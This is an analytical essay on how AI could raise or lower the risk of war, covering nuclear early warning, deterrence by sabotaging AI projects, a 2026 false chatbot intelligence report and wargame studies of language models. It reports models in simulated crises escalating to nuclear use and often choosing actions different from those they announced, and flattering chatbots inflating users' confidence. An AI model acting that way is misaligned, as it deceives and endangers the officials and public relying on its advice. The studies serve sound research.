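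Suppose a real attack comes once in 1,000 years, and the sensors always detect it but also give a false alarm once every 20 years. Then only about 2% of alarms are real. If AI makes false alarms ten times rarer, that share rises to about 17%, so most alarms are still false. But leaders may be more willing to act on an alarm because they trust the improved system.

A state that fears losing contact with its forces may also allow more commanders to launch on their own authority. Destroying the capital would then no longer prevent retaliation. But if 50 commanders each have a 0.01% chance per year of launching by mistake, the combined risk is about 0.5% a year, or 22% over 50 years.

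Automated retaliation would go further, because nobody would have to decide to retaliate. That would address Brodie's worry that a rational government might see no point in retaliating after an attack. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union developed a partly automated system called Perimeter. Accounts differ, but according to Horowitz, in most of them the system would detect a nuclear attack, try to contact the General Staff, and give local commanders authority to launch if nobody answered.

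Automating retaliation also removes the chance for a person to notice a mistake. In 1983 a Soviet warning system falsely indicated an American missile attack. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged that the system had malfunctioned and told his superiors so instead of reporting an attack. Suppose automation cuts the chance of an enemy attack from 0.5% to 0.2% a year. It would make nuclear war less likely only if the chance of the system launching by mistake were below 0.3% a year, and no test could realistically establish that.

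Horowitz expects automation to be most tempting to the states least confident in their ability to retaliate, such as North Korea and perhaps Pakistan. So if AI makes a state's weapons easier to find, that state may start using AI in more dangerous ways.

AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) doubts that any leader would hand AI the decision to launch. American law calls for keeping a human in the loop, and President Biden and China's president, Xi Jinping, agreed in 2024 that people should control the use of nuclear weapons. But the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* points out that governments have not agreed on what "human in the loop" means or how to enforce it.

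A person may also add little protection if he has only a few minutes to decide and trusts the machine. Horowitz cites experiments in which people using a reliable but imperfect automated aid missed problems the aid did not flag, and followed its advice even when it contradicted their training and other, fully accurate instruments. According to a forecast in AI Frontiers, manoeuvrable hypersonic missiles will cut the time for a decision from 15–30 minutes to less than ten.

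A state that fears a disarming strike has safer ways to protect its weapons than changing its launch orders. It can send another submarine to sea or build decoys, which make such a strike harder without leaving anyone less time to think. But these measures take money and often months of work, while a government can change its launch orders overnight.

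## Could a rival's lead in AI give a state reason to attack first?

A state that fears a rival's AI can hide its own weapons better, but it could also attack the rival's AI project before the AI becomes dangerous.

Advanced AI could produce the kind of shift in power that causes preventive wars. Powell showed that war can be unavoidable if power shifts far and fast enough, and a lead in AI might bring such a shift within months. The shift would come fastest if AI systems took over AI research and each generation designed a better one. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, argue that this could give one country superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks, while its rivals remained well behind. That country might then gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead in power so large that it could impose its will on every rival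 and stay ahead.

The leading country would also struggle to convince rivals that it would show restraint. It would have every reason to promise restraint before it had superintelligence, but no rival could punish it for breaking that promise afterwards. Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that an American promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes would reassure Russia.

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that this risk of attack undermines the usual case for racing to lead in AI. A government that races because it thinks the winner will dominate everyone else should expect a losing rival to think the same and consider war.

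### What would the attacker have to believe?

A state that fears a rival's AI has reason to attack first only if it also believes that AI can bring a decisive advantage, that the rival will soon have it, that the advantage will last, and that the rival would use it to destroy or subjugate others. The state must also believe that an attack would delay the rival long enough to matter, and that it could bear the consequences of attacking.

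The table shows how quickly doubts about these beliefs add up. It assumes that domination by the rival and a general war would each be a loss of 100 for the attacker, and that an attack has a 40% chance of preventing domination. Each probability is conditional on the beliefs above it being true.

| | Doubtful government | Worried government | Convinced government |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI can bring a decisive advantage | 50% | 70% | 90% |
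| The rival will soon have it | 50% | 70% | 90% |
| The advantage will last | 50% | 70% | 90% |
| The rival would use it to dominate | 50% | 70% | 90% |
| All four | 6% | 24% | 66% |
| Highest risk of general war it would accept | 2.5% | 10% | 26% |

A government that gives each step a 50% chance would accept at most a 2.5% risk of general war, while one that is 90% sure of each step would accept about ten times that risk. If a general war were ten times worse than domination, all three limits would be a tenth as large.

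A government needs much less conviction to attempt covert sabotage than to launch a missile strike. If a cyberattack had only a 10% chance of preventing domination, the doubtful government would still accept a 0.6% risk of war to try it, and it might think the real risk is smaller.

This kind of multiplication can also understate a danger, because the four beliefs are likely to occur together. A leader who trusts a dramatic forecast about AI will probably accept most of the beliefs that come with it.

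### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In 2025 Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang proposed that states could use this danger to restrain one another. Under their proposal, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), if a state tried to gain sole control of superintelligence, its rivals would sabotage the project. A state that expected this would have less reason to try. They thought the great powers were already in this position because AI projects are easy to sabotage.

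The sabotage would escalate in steps. A rival might begin by secretly corrupting the training of a new model, then move to open cyberattacks, strikes on datacentres, and finally attacks on targets unrelated to AI. Each step would show the rival's resolve and give the other side a chance to stop. Hendrycks and Khoja also want governments to discuss which activities would provoke sabotage, to allow inspections, and to avoid protecting their AI projects so heavily that others see the protection itself as a drastic escalation.

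Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) works differently from mutual assured destruction, despite the similar name. Nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of punishment after an attack, while MAIM relies mostly on the threat of denial, which means stopping a project before it succeeds. Hendrycks and Khoja compare it to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. MAIM therefore doesn't depend on attribution, since sabotaging a training run sets the project back whether or not the saboteur is identified. They hope only that MAIM will hold for some years, until governments can agree on something easier to verify.

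MAIM is also less stable than nuclear deterrence because a state that relies on sabotage can't wait indefinitely in a crisis. It loses its chance once the rival finishes its project or moves it somewhere safe, whereas a state with a secure second-strike capability can wait and still be able to retaliate.

### Would the threat of sabotage work?

In *Refining MAIM* (2025), MIRI, a research institute that wants to prevent the development of superintelligence, tests the MAIM proposal against seven conditions for successful deterrence. It doubts the proposal would work, mainly because there is no clear threshold for attacking. Hendrycks had suggested that rivals act when AI research becomes fully automated, which MIRI thinks is dangerously late. A state could also approach that point gradually. If AI does 50% of the research this year, 55% next year and 60% the year after, rivals have no obvious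 moment to attack. A government couldn't easily set the threshold at a particular ability either, because even developers can't reliably predict what their next model will be able to do.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence doesn't need a precise threshold. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive, and no rival has taken down the American power grid. Early, limited sabotage could show where the threshold is. Another critic, David Abecassis, warned that automated research might produce superintelligence within days or weeks, too fast for anyone to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections say it would take months or years.

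The power-grid example is weak evidence that vague threats work, since the difficulty of attacking a grid may also deter states. Everybody would also recognise a blackout as an attack, whereas AI companies routinely train better models. Vague threats are more likely to work against acts that both sides already regard as hostile.

MIRI also objects that a foreign government would struggle to tell how far an AI project had advanced. Without inspections, a state may not know when to carry out its threat of sabotage, yet the original proposal said that this threat would give states the leverage to demand inspections. MIRI thinks a state could avoid this circularity only by threatening other targets, which would be closer to blackmail.

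Hendrycks and Khoja answer that poor visibility is a danger in a race to superintelligence whatever policy governments follow. They add that intelligence agencies already spy on foreign technology and that security at most AI companies is lax. These points are fair, but MAIM requires more accurate intelligence than ordinary spying does, because a mistaken report could lead to an attack on a harmless project.

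The third dispute is about how much sabotage would achieve. Developers watch a model's performance closely during training, so they would probably notice interference and go back to a saved copy. Destroying the hardware is harder. MIRI notes that Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of the machines it could have reached. AI hardware is spread over many sites, and operators could switch off the power before a worm got far. In two wargames described by MIRI, the American and Chinese sides commonly sabotaged each other's projects, which slowed the projects but didn't stop them.

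*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay by a RAND researcher, adds that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons.

Hendrycks and Khoja think the projects are more fragile than this. The most advanced ones need hardware worth billions of dollars, in datacentres so large and hot that they are hard to put underground. Only a few suppliers make the best equipment, and a powerful state could block its supply for months or years. Protecting all this would take time and money that a country in a race would rather spend on research.

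Even if they are right, the fragility of AI projects may not be enough to deter states from starting them. Suppose a project costs 5 and success would be worth 100. If sabotage stops it 90% of the time, the remaining 10% chance of success is worth 10, so the project is still worth starting. Sabotage would have to work more than 95% of the time to make the project not worth starting. MIRI concludes that MAIM would have to rely on wider punishment, with a much greater risk of war. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND similarly argued that the threat of losing its programme gives a state little reason to stop, because a state that stops voluntarily loses its programme too.

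Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful even against a state determined to race, because it would push that state towards less dangerous methods and make it spend more on protection. If the state ignored every warning, its rivals would also learn something about its intentions. These arguments give more reason to expect sabotage to slow a race than to expect the threat of sabotage to prevent one.

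### How likely is an attack?

In a later paper, *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, the policy researcher Oscar Delaney reduces the argument to three claims about a race that the United States is leading. He is about 70% sure that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence. If China did expect this, he thinks there is about a 60% chance that it would attack American AI projects and delay them by at least six months. If that happened, he gives a 60% chance that the United States would back down. Multiplying these gives about a 25% chance that all three claims hold.

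His first two figures alone imply a 42% chance of effective attacks, and a 17% chance that the United States carries on despite them. But these attacks need not mean war. The possible methods he lists range from cyberattacks and hired saboteurs, through the assassination of researchers and missile strikes, to a nuclear explosion high above the United States that would destroy electronics over a wide area. He thinks China is much less likely to use those near the end of the list.

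Delaney is doubtful mainly because China would fear escalation and might expect to catch up. China could copy American methods or steal the models, though it might lack the computing power to run them on the same scale. Russia has less hope of catching up, so it may have more reason to attack. Hendrycks and Khoja worry that countries with weak AI programmes might choose open war if they lost hope of stealing or disrupting the leader's models.

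RAND researchers reached a more reassuring conclusion about war itself. Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, worked through three scenarios for how fear of a shift in power could lead to an attack, and judged the probability of war low in absolute terms. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, a newsletter by a co-founder of Anthropic, quotes the four things that matter in their framework:

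- what kind of shift in power the state expects
- how well different preventive strategies would work
- what those strategies would cost
- whether the state thinks conflict with the rival is inevitable, including extreme demands once the rival is stronger

The danger that a state will attack first is greatest if its leaders expect AI to bring explosive economic growth and decisive military power, and expect the first country to gain these to stay ahead. The danger is smaller if armies and businesses take years to put new AI to use, because a country that is behind then has time to respond.

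Burdette and Demelash also found that a state would be more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on advanced AI than to stop a rival from gaining one, even though the country that is behind has more to fear. A state with a monopoly would know that the technology works, so its first belief would no longer be a forecast. In the table, raising that belief to 100% doubles the risk of war that the doubtful government will accept. The state would also be attacking a weaker rival, probably with better weapons. But the finding is a judgement about scenarios nobody has experienced, and America's nuclear monopoly ended without such an attack.

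A state might attack over an advantage that does not exist. Karl Mueller, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, stresses that stability depends on what leaders believe about the technology. Fearon may be right that AI won't make a disarming nuclear strike possible, but a government that expects it to could attack anyway. Clark thinks advisers who persuade leaders that AI will transform the world may make them regulate it more carefully, but may also make them readier to attack a rival over it.

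Sarah Kreps thinks the most dangerous time is the period before advanced AI arrives, when governments have to guess what their rivals have and intend. She suggests that a faster and more open race might be safer, because it would shorten this period and give both sides the same information. Miles Brundage, writing in the same volume, thinks speed is the danger, because companies and governments in a hurry neglect safety and security.

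Kreps's proposal would help if the main cause of war were misjudgement. It would do little about a commitment problem, because two governments could fully agree about what AI was about to do and still fight over it. The proposal could even make that problem worse by leaving the rising state less time to make concessions.

### What did attacks on nuclear programmes achieve?

The closest precedents are attacks on nuclear programmes, which were also meant to stop a rival from gaining a new source of power. In 2010, Kreps and Matthew Fuhrmann published a study of known cases between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered it. They found that states were more likely to attack or consider attacking when the two countries had recently fought, when their foreign policies differed widely, and when the target was a harsh dictatorship.

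Governments have often considered attacking a rival's nuclear program and decided against it. American officials discussed striking China's nuclear sites before its first test in 1964, and in 1969 a Soviet diplomat asked how the United States would react if the Soviet Union attacked those sites. India considered bombing Pakistan's enrichment plant in the 1980s, and the Clinton administration prepared options for a strike on North Korea in 1994. All three target countries went on to test nuclear weapons, and none has used them in war.

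Many of the attacks carried out were part of wars that had begun for other reasons. The Allies raided a plant in Norway that made heavy water for German nuclear research, Iran and Iraq bombed each other's reactors in the 1980s, and the United States bombed Iraqi facilities in 1991. The table shows four attacks that either took place outside such wars or began a war.

| Target | Attacker | What followed |
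|---|---|---|
| Iraq's Osirak reactor, 1981 | Israel | Iraq started a larger, secret weapons programme, which the 1991 war and later inspections ended |
| Syria's reactor at al-Kibar, 2007 | Israel | Syria is not known to have rebuilt it, and civil war began in 2011 |
| Iran's centrifuges at Natanz, about 2009–2010 | Stuxnet, probably made by the United States and Israel | Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges and kept expanding |
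| Iran's main nuclear sites, 2025 | Israel and the United States | The Pentagon estimated a delay of one to two years, but both countries attacked Iran again after eight months |

The delays are hard to measure because nobody knows how fast the programmes would otherwise have gone. Israel's destruction of Iraq's Osirak reactor is the most disputed case. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argued in 2011 that Iraq's effort had been unfocused before the raid, and that the raid made Saddam Hussein determined to build a bomb. If so, the raid may have brought an Iraqi bomb closer. The attack on Syria seems to have worked much better, partly because Syria could not easily replace its only reactor.

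This record suggests that governments sometimes attack over an expected shift in power, but prefer weak targets. Since the Second World War, no state has bombed the nuclear weapons programme of a great power. An attack on American or Chinese datacentres would hit a country with nuclear weapons and strong conventional forces, so the Soviet Union's restraint towards China in 1969 is a better guide than Israel's raids.

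Nuclear programmes also have a clearer threshold. Inspectors can measure how far a country has enriched its uranium, and a bomb needs a known amount of it. Governments have no similar way to measure whether a rival's AI has become dangerous. A destroyed reactor also takes years to rebuild, whereas an AI developer can store copies of its software in many places.

But short delays might matter more in AI. Pimpale puts the American lead over China at about seven months, so setting the United States back six months would remove most of it. The attacker gains this only if the victim doesn't respond in kind. If each country set the other back six months, the lead would still be seven months, and both would have more reason to fear an attack.

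### Could the leader promise restraint?

If a state would attack because it expects its rival to abuse a lead in AI, the rival could try to change that expectation. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) examine how the United States might convince other countries that it would not threaten their survival even if AI made this easy. They think this would be very hard if everyone knew the United States was about to gain a decisive advantage. But other governments may doubt that such an advantage is possible, that the United States will get it, or that the United States would use it to destroy them, so reassurance only has to reduce a fear that is already uncertain. If reassurance halved the worried government's estimate of the chance that the United States would use its advantage this way, from 70% to 35%, the risk of war that this government would accept would fall from about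 10% to 5%.

The usual ways to make a promise believable work badly here. A large sacrifice by the United States might not prove its good intentions, because an aggressive government could make the same sacrifice to avoid a preventive attack. For example, if avoiding an attack is worth 50 to a restrained government and 100 to an aggressive one, which hopes to dominate everyone later, the aggressive government will accept any loss the restrained one would. A public promise may not be believable either, because American voters may not punish a president for breaking a promise to an enemy, and a state with overwhelming power would have little to fear from foreign anger.

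Intentions can also change. Other countries may trust the present American government and still worry about the next one, or about what so much power would do to the people who held it.

Patell and Guest find it more promising to set up a valuable deposit that the United States would lose if it broke its word. If an aggressive government stood to gain 50 from domination, a deposit worth 60 would be enough to restrain it. But the gain might be 500, and AI could make the country so rich that a deposit that looks huge today would seem trivial.

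The United States could also try to make domination impossible, for example by building AI systems that refuse to help overthrow foreign governments. But developers can't yet make models refuse reliably. Other countries would also need to check that the known systems had this restriction and that no secret system lacked it, which might mean tracking computing power across the United States. Even a system that followed the restriction might invent something with a military use, or help design a successor without the restriction.

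For the near term, Patell and Guest suggest combining weaker measures. Diplomats could keep explaining American aims, and developers could add respect for other countries' sovereignty to the documents that set out how their models should behave. No single measure would be convincing, but together they might be enough for a rival that was already unsure, especially one that expected to catch up in a few years and needed reassurance only until then.

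Patell and Guest argue that a government promise matters even though private companies build the most advanced American AI, because the American military already buys from these companies and foreign governments may see them as part of the state anyway. Chinese military researchers drew such links between companies and the state after AlphaGo, a program made by Google-owned DeepMind, mastered the board game Go.

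### Preparing for the worst, or agreeing to slow down

A country can also prepare for advanced AI without trying to stop anyone from building it. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy*, recommend that the United States make its AI industry harder to disable and develop defences against AI-enabled weapons. They want the country to avoid disaster however the race goes and to keep its options open, rather than to win the race or slow it down.

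This approach makes an attack less likely to delay a country's AI work, because its computing is spread over many protected sites. It also gives a rival with good defences less reason to think that a lead in AI would be decisive. The second effect is easier to welcome, because protecting AI projects also removes the vulnerability that MAIM relies on. Delaney notes that supporters of MAIM should want remote datacentres and imperfect security, while people who prefer an American lead should want the opposite.

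Protecting computers against sabotage could provoke the attack it is meant to prevent. Suppose sabotage has a 40% chance of working today and will have a 5% chance once the rival has moved its computers underground. A state that might want to attack later then has a strong reason to attack before the move is finished. Protection is safer if it comes early, when few people expect the AI to be decisive.

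Mutual limits would address the fear more directly, since neither side would gain the lead the other dreads. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries that each choose between careful development and a faster approach that neglects safety. Suppose being first is worth 10 and being second is worth 2. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance of being first, but a country that rushes alone has an 80% chance. If a rushed project wins, both countries suffer the harm in the first column.

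| Harm from rushed AI | Both careful | One rushes: it gets | One rushes: the other gets | Both rush |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 each | 6.8 | 2.0 | 4 each |
| 4 | 6 each | 5.2 | 0.4 | 2 each |

When the harm is 2, each country does better by rushing, whatever the other does, so both end up with 4 instead of 6. When the harm is 4, neither gains by rushing if the other is careful, but each still rushes if it expects the other to. Abraham and colleagues also find that greater perceived danger makes cooperation more stable but doesn't guarantee it, because the two sides still have to trust each other to be careful.

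That trust would require verification. MIRI would set limits much earlier than MAIM does, on making advanced chips or on large concentrations of computing power, because these are easier to see than research progress. These limits would delay the benefits of AI. Hendrycks and Khoja also hope for datacentre inspections and ways to verify where chips are, but expect governments to accept them only under the threat of sabotage.

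Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, think traditional arms control is poorly suited to AI. Military and civilian AI are often the same technology, so inspectors would need access to a country's military and commercial secrets. They instead propose a cartel of leading states and companies that would make military AI recognisable, for example through special hardware or markings, and shut out companies that don't comply.

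Limits on AI would not remove the possibility of preventive attack either, because someone would have to stop a country that ignored them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, wrote in 2023 that the countries in an agreement to halt advanced AI should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike." Under such a threat, a country would at least know the rule in advance and could avoid attack by following it. But a country with nuclear weapons might doubt that anyone would carry out the threat.

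## Does AI help or hinder leaders in judging the risk of war?

A government that attacks out of fear needs a sound estimate of its rival's strength and intentions. AI could improve that estimate by finding patterns that human analysts miss. But AI also makes part of each side's strength harder to see and gives leaders a new way to become confident in wrong estimates.

### Will rivals agree more about who would win?

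In the earlier example of mutual optimism, A and B could not settle because they put their own chances of winning at 70% and 60%, which add up to 1.3, above the limit of 1.25. Suppose A uses software to count vehicles in satellite images, learns that B's army is larger than it thought, and lowers its estimate to 60%. The estimates now add up to 1.2, so the two can settle.

However, armies increasingly depend on software, which satellites cannot photograph. Two drones that look identical may differ greatly in how well they find targets, and an update can change that overnight. Suppose A and B have equal armies, and each has secretly developed software that it thinks raises its chance of winning from 50% to 70%. Their estimates add up to 140%, so no deal would satisfy both. If each knew about the other's software, both would lower their estimates to 50%.

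Each side could reveal its software, but that might help the other counter it. Japan hid its plans from Russia in 1904 for the same reason. Brendan Rittenhouse Green and Austin Long argued in a 2020 article, *Conceal or Reveal?*, that a state is more willing to reveal a secret capability if it has other ways to do the same job and doesn't expect its rival to find a good countermeasure. In the 1980s, for example, the US Navy let the Soviet Union see that it could hunt Soviet missile submarines, while the United States tried to keep secret a programme for disrupting Soviet military communications.

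In the example, if A reveals its software and B has an 80% chance of finding a countermeasure, A's average chance of winning falls from 70% to 54%. If B has a 10% chance of finding one, A's average chance of winning falls only to 68%, a small loss that may be worth accepting for a better deal.

AI could make governments more or less willing to reveal their military capabilities. A rival that learns how a targeting program works may be able to fool it with new decoys, which is a reason to hide it. But programmers can replace a program much faster than a shipyard can replace a submarine, so revealing the program may matter less. I expect governments to hide tools that exploit a particular flaw in a rival's computers, because the rival can repair the flaw once it knows about it. For other software, the effect on private information is uncertain.

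Better intelligence about weapons also does little to help leaders judge an opponent's resolve. A week before Argentina landed on the Falklands in 1982, no spy could have found a British order to send a task force there, because Britain began preparing the force only about two days before the landing.

New technology may also lead leaders to expect a quick war. Brookings' *Artificial intelligence, international security, and the risk of war* warns that a partial lead in AI could have this effect, citing Germany's confidence in its railways and industry before 1914 and America's confidence in helicopters in Vietnam. These cases show that leaders can expect too much of a new technology, but not how often they do, because the commentary picks wars that went badly and acknowledges that some quick victories occur.

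### The false report about a Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, American forces prepared to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East because of a false intelligence report that it was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026) disclosed the incident on 18 September in a CNN article, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

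Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China* reports that an analyst asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's manifest, which had come from US Special Operations Command Pacific in Hawaii. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepted communications and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the findings into a standard intelligence report, and sent it out. Shortly before the planned boarding, officials looked more closely at the report, discovered the chatbot's mistake and called off the operation.

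This account rests on anonymous sources. According to BOL News' *AI-generated false report puts Chinese ship in U.S. crosshairs*, four people said the military had prepared to intercept the ship, but only two said aircraft were in the air and armed personnel were getting ready to board. The Pentagon and the command in Hawaii did not respond to requests for comment. CNN could not find out what the ship was really carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product.

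One source told CNN that the report "almost started a war", but nobody knows how China would have responded to a boarding. In 1993 the United States accused another Chinese ship, the Yinhe, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. American forces followed it for weeks, until inspectors searched it in Saudi Arabia and found none. China protested angrily but did not use force. However, China had agreed to that inspection, and an armed boarding during a war would have been more dangerous. The Yinhe incident also shows that intelligence agencies can make this kind of mistake without a chatbot.

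AI may have made the 2026 mistake harder to notice by presenting a weak conclusion in a kind of document that officers are used to trusting. It can also produce more reports than anyone has time to check. Știrile ProTV's *Un raport generat cu AI a dus SUA aproape de o operațiune*, a Romanian summary of the CNN story, reports that some senior intelligence officials think AI has put analysts under pressure to work faster. One source also said the 2026 mistake was not the only such error since AI tools spread through the government.

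Suppose an office writes 500 reports a year, 2% of them contain a serious error, and reviewers check every report and catch 90% of the errors. One bad report a year gets through. Now suppose AI lets the office write 2,500 reports a year and halves the error rate to 1%, but the reviewers still have time to check only 500. About 20 bad reports a year then get through, although the average report is more accurate.

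The Pentagon is nevertheless trying to spread AI quickly. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a strategy to give three million military and civilian staff access to the leading American models. Officials told CNN that different parts of the government use different tools and safety rules, with no common way to verify the tools' output.

### Do people check what the machine tells them?

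Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on automated advice. In a 2024 study, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested for it in 9,000 adults in nine countries, who identified aircraft and could change their answers after receiving advice from an AI system or a human analyst. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge tended to trust it too much, and this tendency levelled off among those who knew most.

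Several of CNN's sources said that younger analysts, who are used to chatbots, are more likely to trust them without enough questioning. That fits Horowitz and Kahn's result if these analysts use chatbots often but know little about how the tools fail. The study's participants were members of the public, though, and no lives depended on whether they identified an aircraft correctly.

Newer studies of chatbots have had similar results. Defense One (2026) describes a study from Wharton, the American business school, which found that people relied on an AI's judgement even when they knew it was wrong. Researchers at Princeton found that flattering chatbots gave people false confidence and reinforced their existing views. If the leaders of two rival states each asked such a chatbot about their prospects in a war, both could become more optimistic. But these studies did not test military officers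 working under formal rules.

Relying on an accurate AI system is often sensible, but it can remove a second check while the official procedure stays the same. Suppose an AI system mistakes 10% of harmless ships for threats, and an officer who examines the evidence independently mistakes 20%. If the military boards a ship only when both identify it as a threat, it will board 2% of harmless ships. If half the time the officer accepts the AI's answer without checking, the military will board 6%. If he never checks, it will board 10%, even though a person still approves every boarding.

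Even the 2% figure holds only if the officer and the AI make unrelated mistakes. If the same misleading message fools both, the officer's approval does little to catch the error. Reviewers therefore need to see the original evidence, as the officials who stopped the boarding apparently did.

### What do language models do in simulated crises?

Leaders could also ask AI what to do in a crisis. Two studies from 2024 tested what language models, the systems behind chatbots, might recommend. Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had several models run invented countries, and most of them escalated, in rare cases to nuclear use. Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national-security experts in a simulated US-China crisis and found that the models could be more aggressive than the experts.

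Those models are now old. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), the political scientist Kenneth Payne tested three later ones, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, in longer games. In each game, two players acted as the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each pair of different models played six games and each model played itself once, making 21 games and 329 turns in total.

Every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced its intended action, and then chose an action, which could differ from the one it had announced. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 options that ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The side that chose the more escalatory action gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. Nuclear actions also had a 5–15% chance of escalating further by accident, and the opponent was not told when this happened.

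In 95% of the games, at least one side reached limited nuclear use or higher on Payne's scale. This overstates how often the models used nuclear weapons, because the 95% includes threats to destroy cities, which the scale ranks above limited use. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, on the fourth turn of a game, and accidents twice turned a lesser choice by GPT-5.2 into all-out war. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession.

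The timing of escalation depended on the model and the scenario. Nine games had no deadline except a 40-turn limit, while the other 12 had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns. GPT-5.2 reached the level of limited nuclear use in only one of its six games without a deadline, but in all eight of its games with a deadline. When it played against itself without a deadline, neither side went beyond announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons.

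The models often did something other than what they had announced.

| Model | Action matched the announcement | Action was more escalatory | Action was less escalatory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 72% | 18% | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50% | 24% | 26% |
| GPT-5.2 | 75% | 10% | 15% |

Claude reliably did what it had announced when little was at stake, but it usually went further at the higher levels of escalation. Its opponents did not adapt, although the game showed them its recent record.

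The models also made some serious errors in predicting each other's moves. Between 6% and 11% of their predictions were at least 200 points too low, on a scale where limited nuclear use was 450 and all-out war was 1,000. In one game, Gemini noted that GPT-5.2 had often failed to follow through on its threats, and predicted a conventional attack. GPT-5.2 instead chose several nuclear strikes, which an accident turned into all-out war. Gemini had relied on GPT-5.2's behavior in less desperate circumstances, like the governments that judged Iran by its earlier, limited responses.

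Threats seldom made an opponent back down. Payne counted 285 conditional threats, and the opponent de-escalated on the next turn after 27% of them. Opponents de-escalated after 25% of moves at the nuclear level. For moves at the level of limited nuclear use or above, Payne gives the rate as 18% in one place and 14% (4 of 28 cases) in another.

These rates don't show that threats had no effect. To measure their effect, we would have to compare these rates with how often opponents de-escalated in similar situations without a threat. The games also could not show whether threats prevent crises, because every game began in one, with one side told to press for an advantage.

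### Why a simulation cannot predict a government

The rules of Payne's game rewarded escalation. A side lost territory if it conceded while its opponent pressed on, and territory decided the winner. Nuclear fighting destroyed armed forces, but civilian deaths did not count against the winner. A real leader who gained a province and lost his capital would hardly think he had won. A threat against cities also had its full effect on territory only after one side had reached the level of nuclear use, which gave the models a reason to go that far.

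The instructions pushed the models in the same direction. In one scenario, the models were told that "the side that strikes first will likely survive and dominate". In another, they were told that defeat would mean the imprisonment or execution of their leaders. The models also had to play characters, including a dramatic leader with a high tolerance for risk. Their choices may reflect how well they followed these instructions as much as what they would advise an official.

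Governments also have ways to halt escalation that the models lacked. Generals can object, allies can refuse to help, and diplomats can propose a deal outside a fixed list of options. Payne accepts that his scenarios are artificial and that 21 games are too few to firmly support all of his findings.

A different test produced much less escalation. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 151 scenarios written by experts, half of them about escalation, and asked what a real country should do. In the escalation scenarios, the models could choose not to escalate, or to threaten or use conventional or nuclear force. Depending on the model, they chose to threaten or use nuclear force in 8% to 23% of answers, and to use it in at most 1.9%.

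The results differ partly because Payne counted whole games, while Jensen and colleagues counted single answers. If two players each had a 2% chance of choosing nuclear use on every turn, at least one would do so in 55% of 20-turn games. That is still well below 95%, so the rules and scenarios probably mattered too.

Jensen and colleagues also found that the models were inconsistent. They asked every question five times, with the options in random order, and a model gave the same answer all five times for only 43% of the escalation questions. Seven of the eight models recommended nuclear options most often when the country they were advising was North Korea. That might reflect a sensible view of North Korea's position or a stereotype, and the results don't show which. An earlier study they cite found that some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when reasoning in Japanese rather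 than English.

An AI model that gives inconsistent advice is especially risky when a leader already wants to attack. If a model recommends a nuclear threat 20% of the time, a leader who asks five times has a 67% chance of getting that recommendation at least once. He can then show it to his colleagues and leave out the other answers.

Two simple measures may make language models escalate less. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) tested them in Rivera and colleagues' wargame, in which each country chooses from 27 actions each day for 14 days. It reports promising first results, but only for one small model. Together, the later studies weaken the idea that language models have a fixed tendency to escalate. How far they escalate depends heavily on the model, the instructions and the rules, so a government would have to test the exact system it planned to use,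 on the kind of question it planned to ask.

### Does speed leave less time for diplomacy?

If AI speeds up military planning and attacks, governments may have to decide before diplomats can find a way out of the crisis. Brookings adds that fast attacks on command systems could make it look possible to eliminate an enemy's leaders quickly. But AI could also detect preparations for an attack sooner, giving diplomats more time.

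If an attack takes 30 days to prepare and the other side's analysts need 20 days to notice, 10 days remain for diplomacy. If AI helps the analysts notice after 5 days, 25 days remain. But if AI also lets the attacker prepare in 6 days, only 1 day remains. AI adds time for diplomacy only if it shortens detection by more days than it shortens preparation.

The Cuban missile crisis shows the value of early warning. In October 1962, American reconnaissance aircraft photographed Soviet missile sites in Cuba while they were still under construction. Many of President Kennedy's advisers first favoured an air strike. He discussed the problem in secret for six days before announcing a naval blockade instead, and the two sides reached a deal the following week. If the Americans had found the missiles later, or if the news had leaked at once, he might have felt he had to decide faster.

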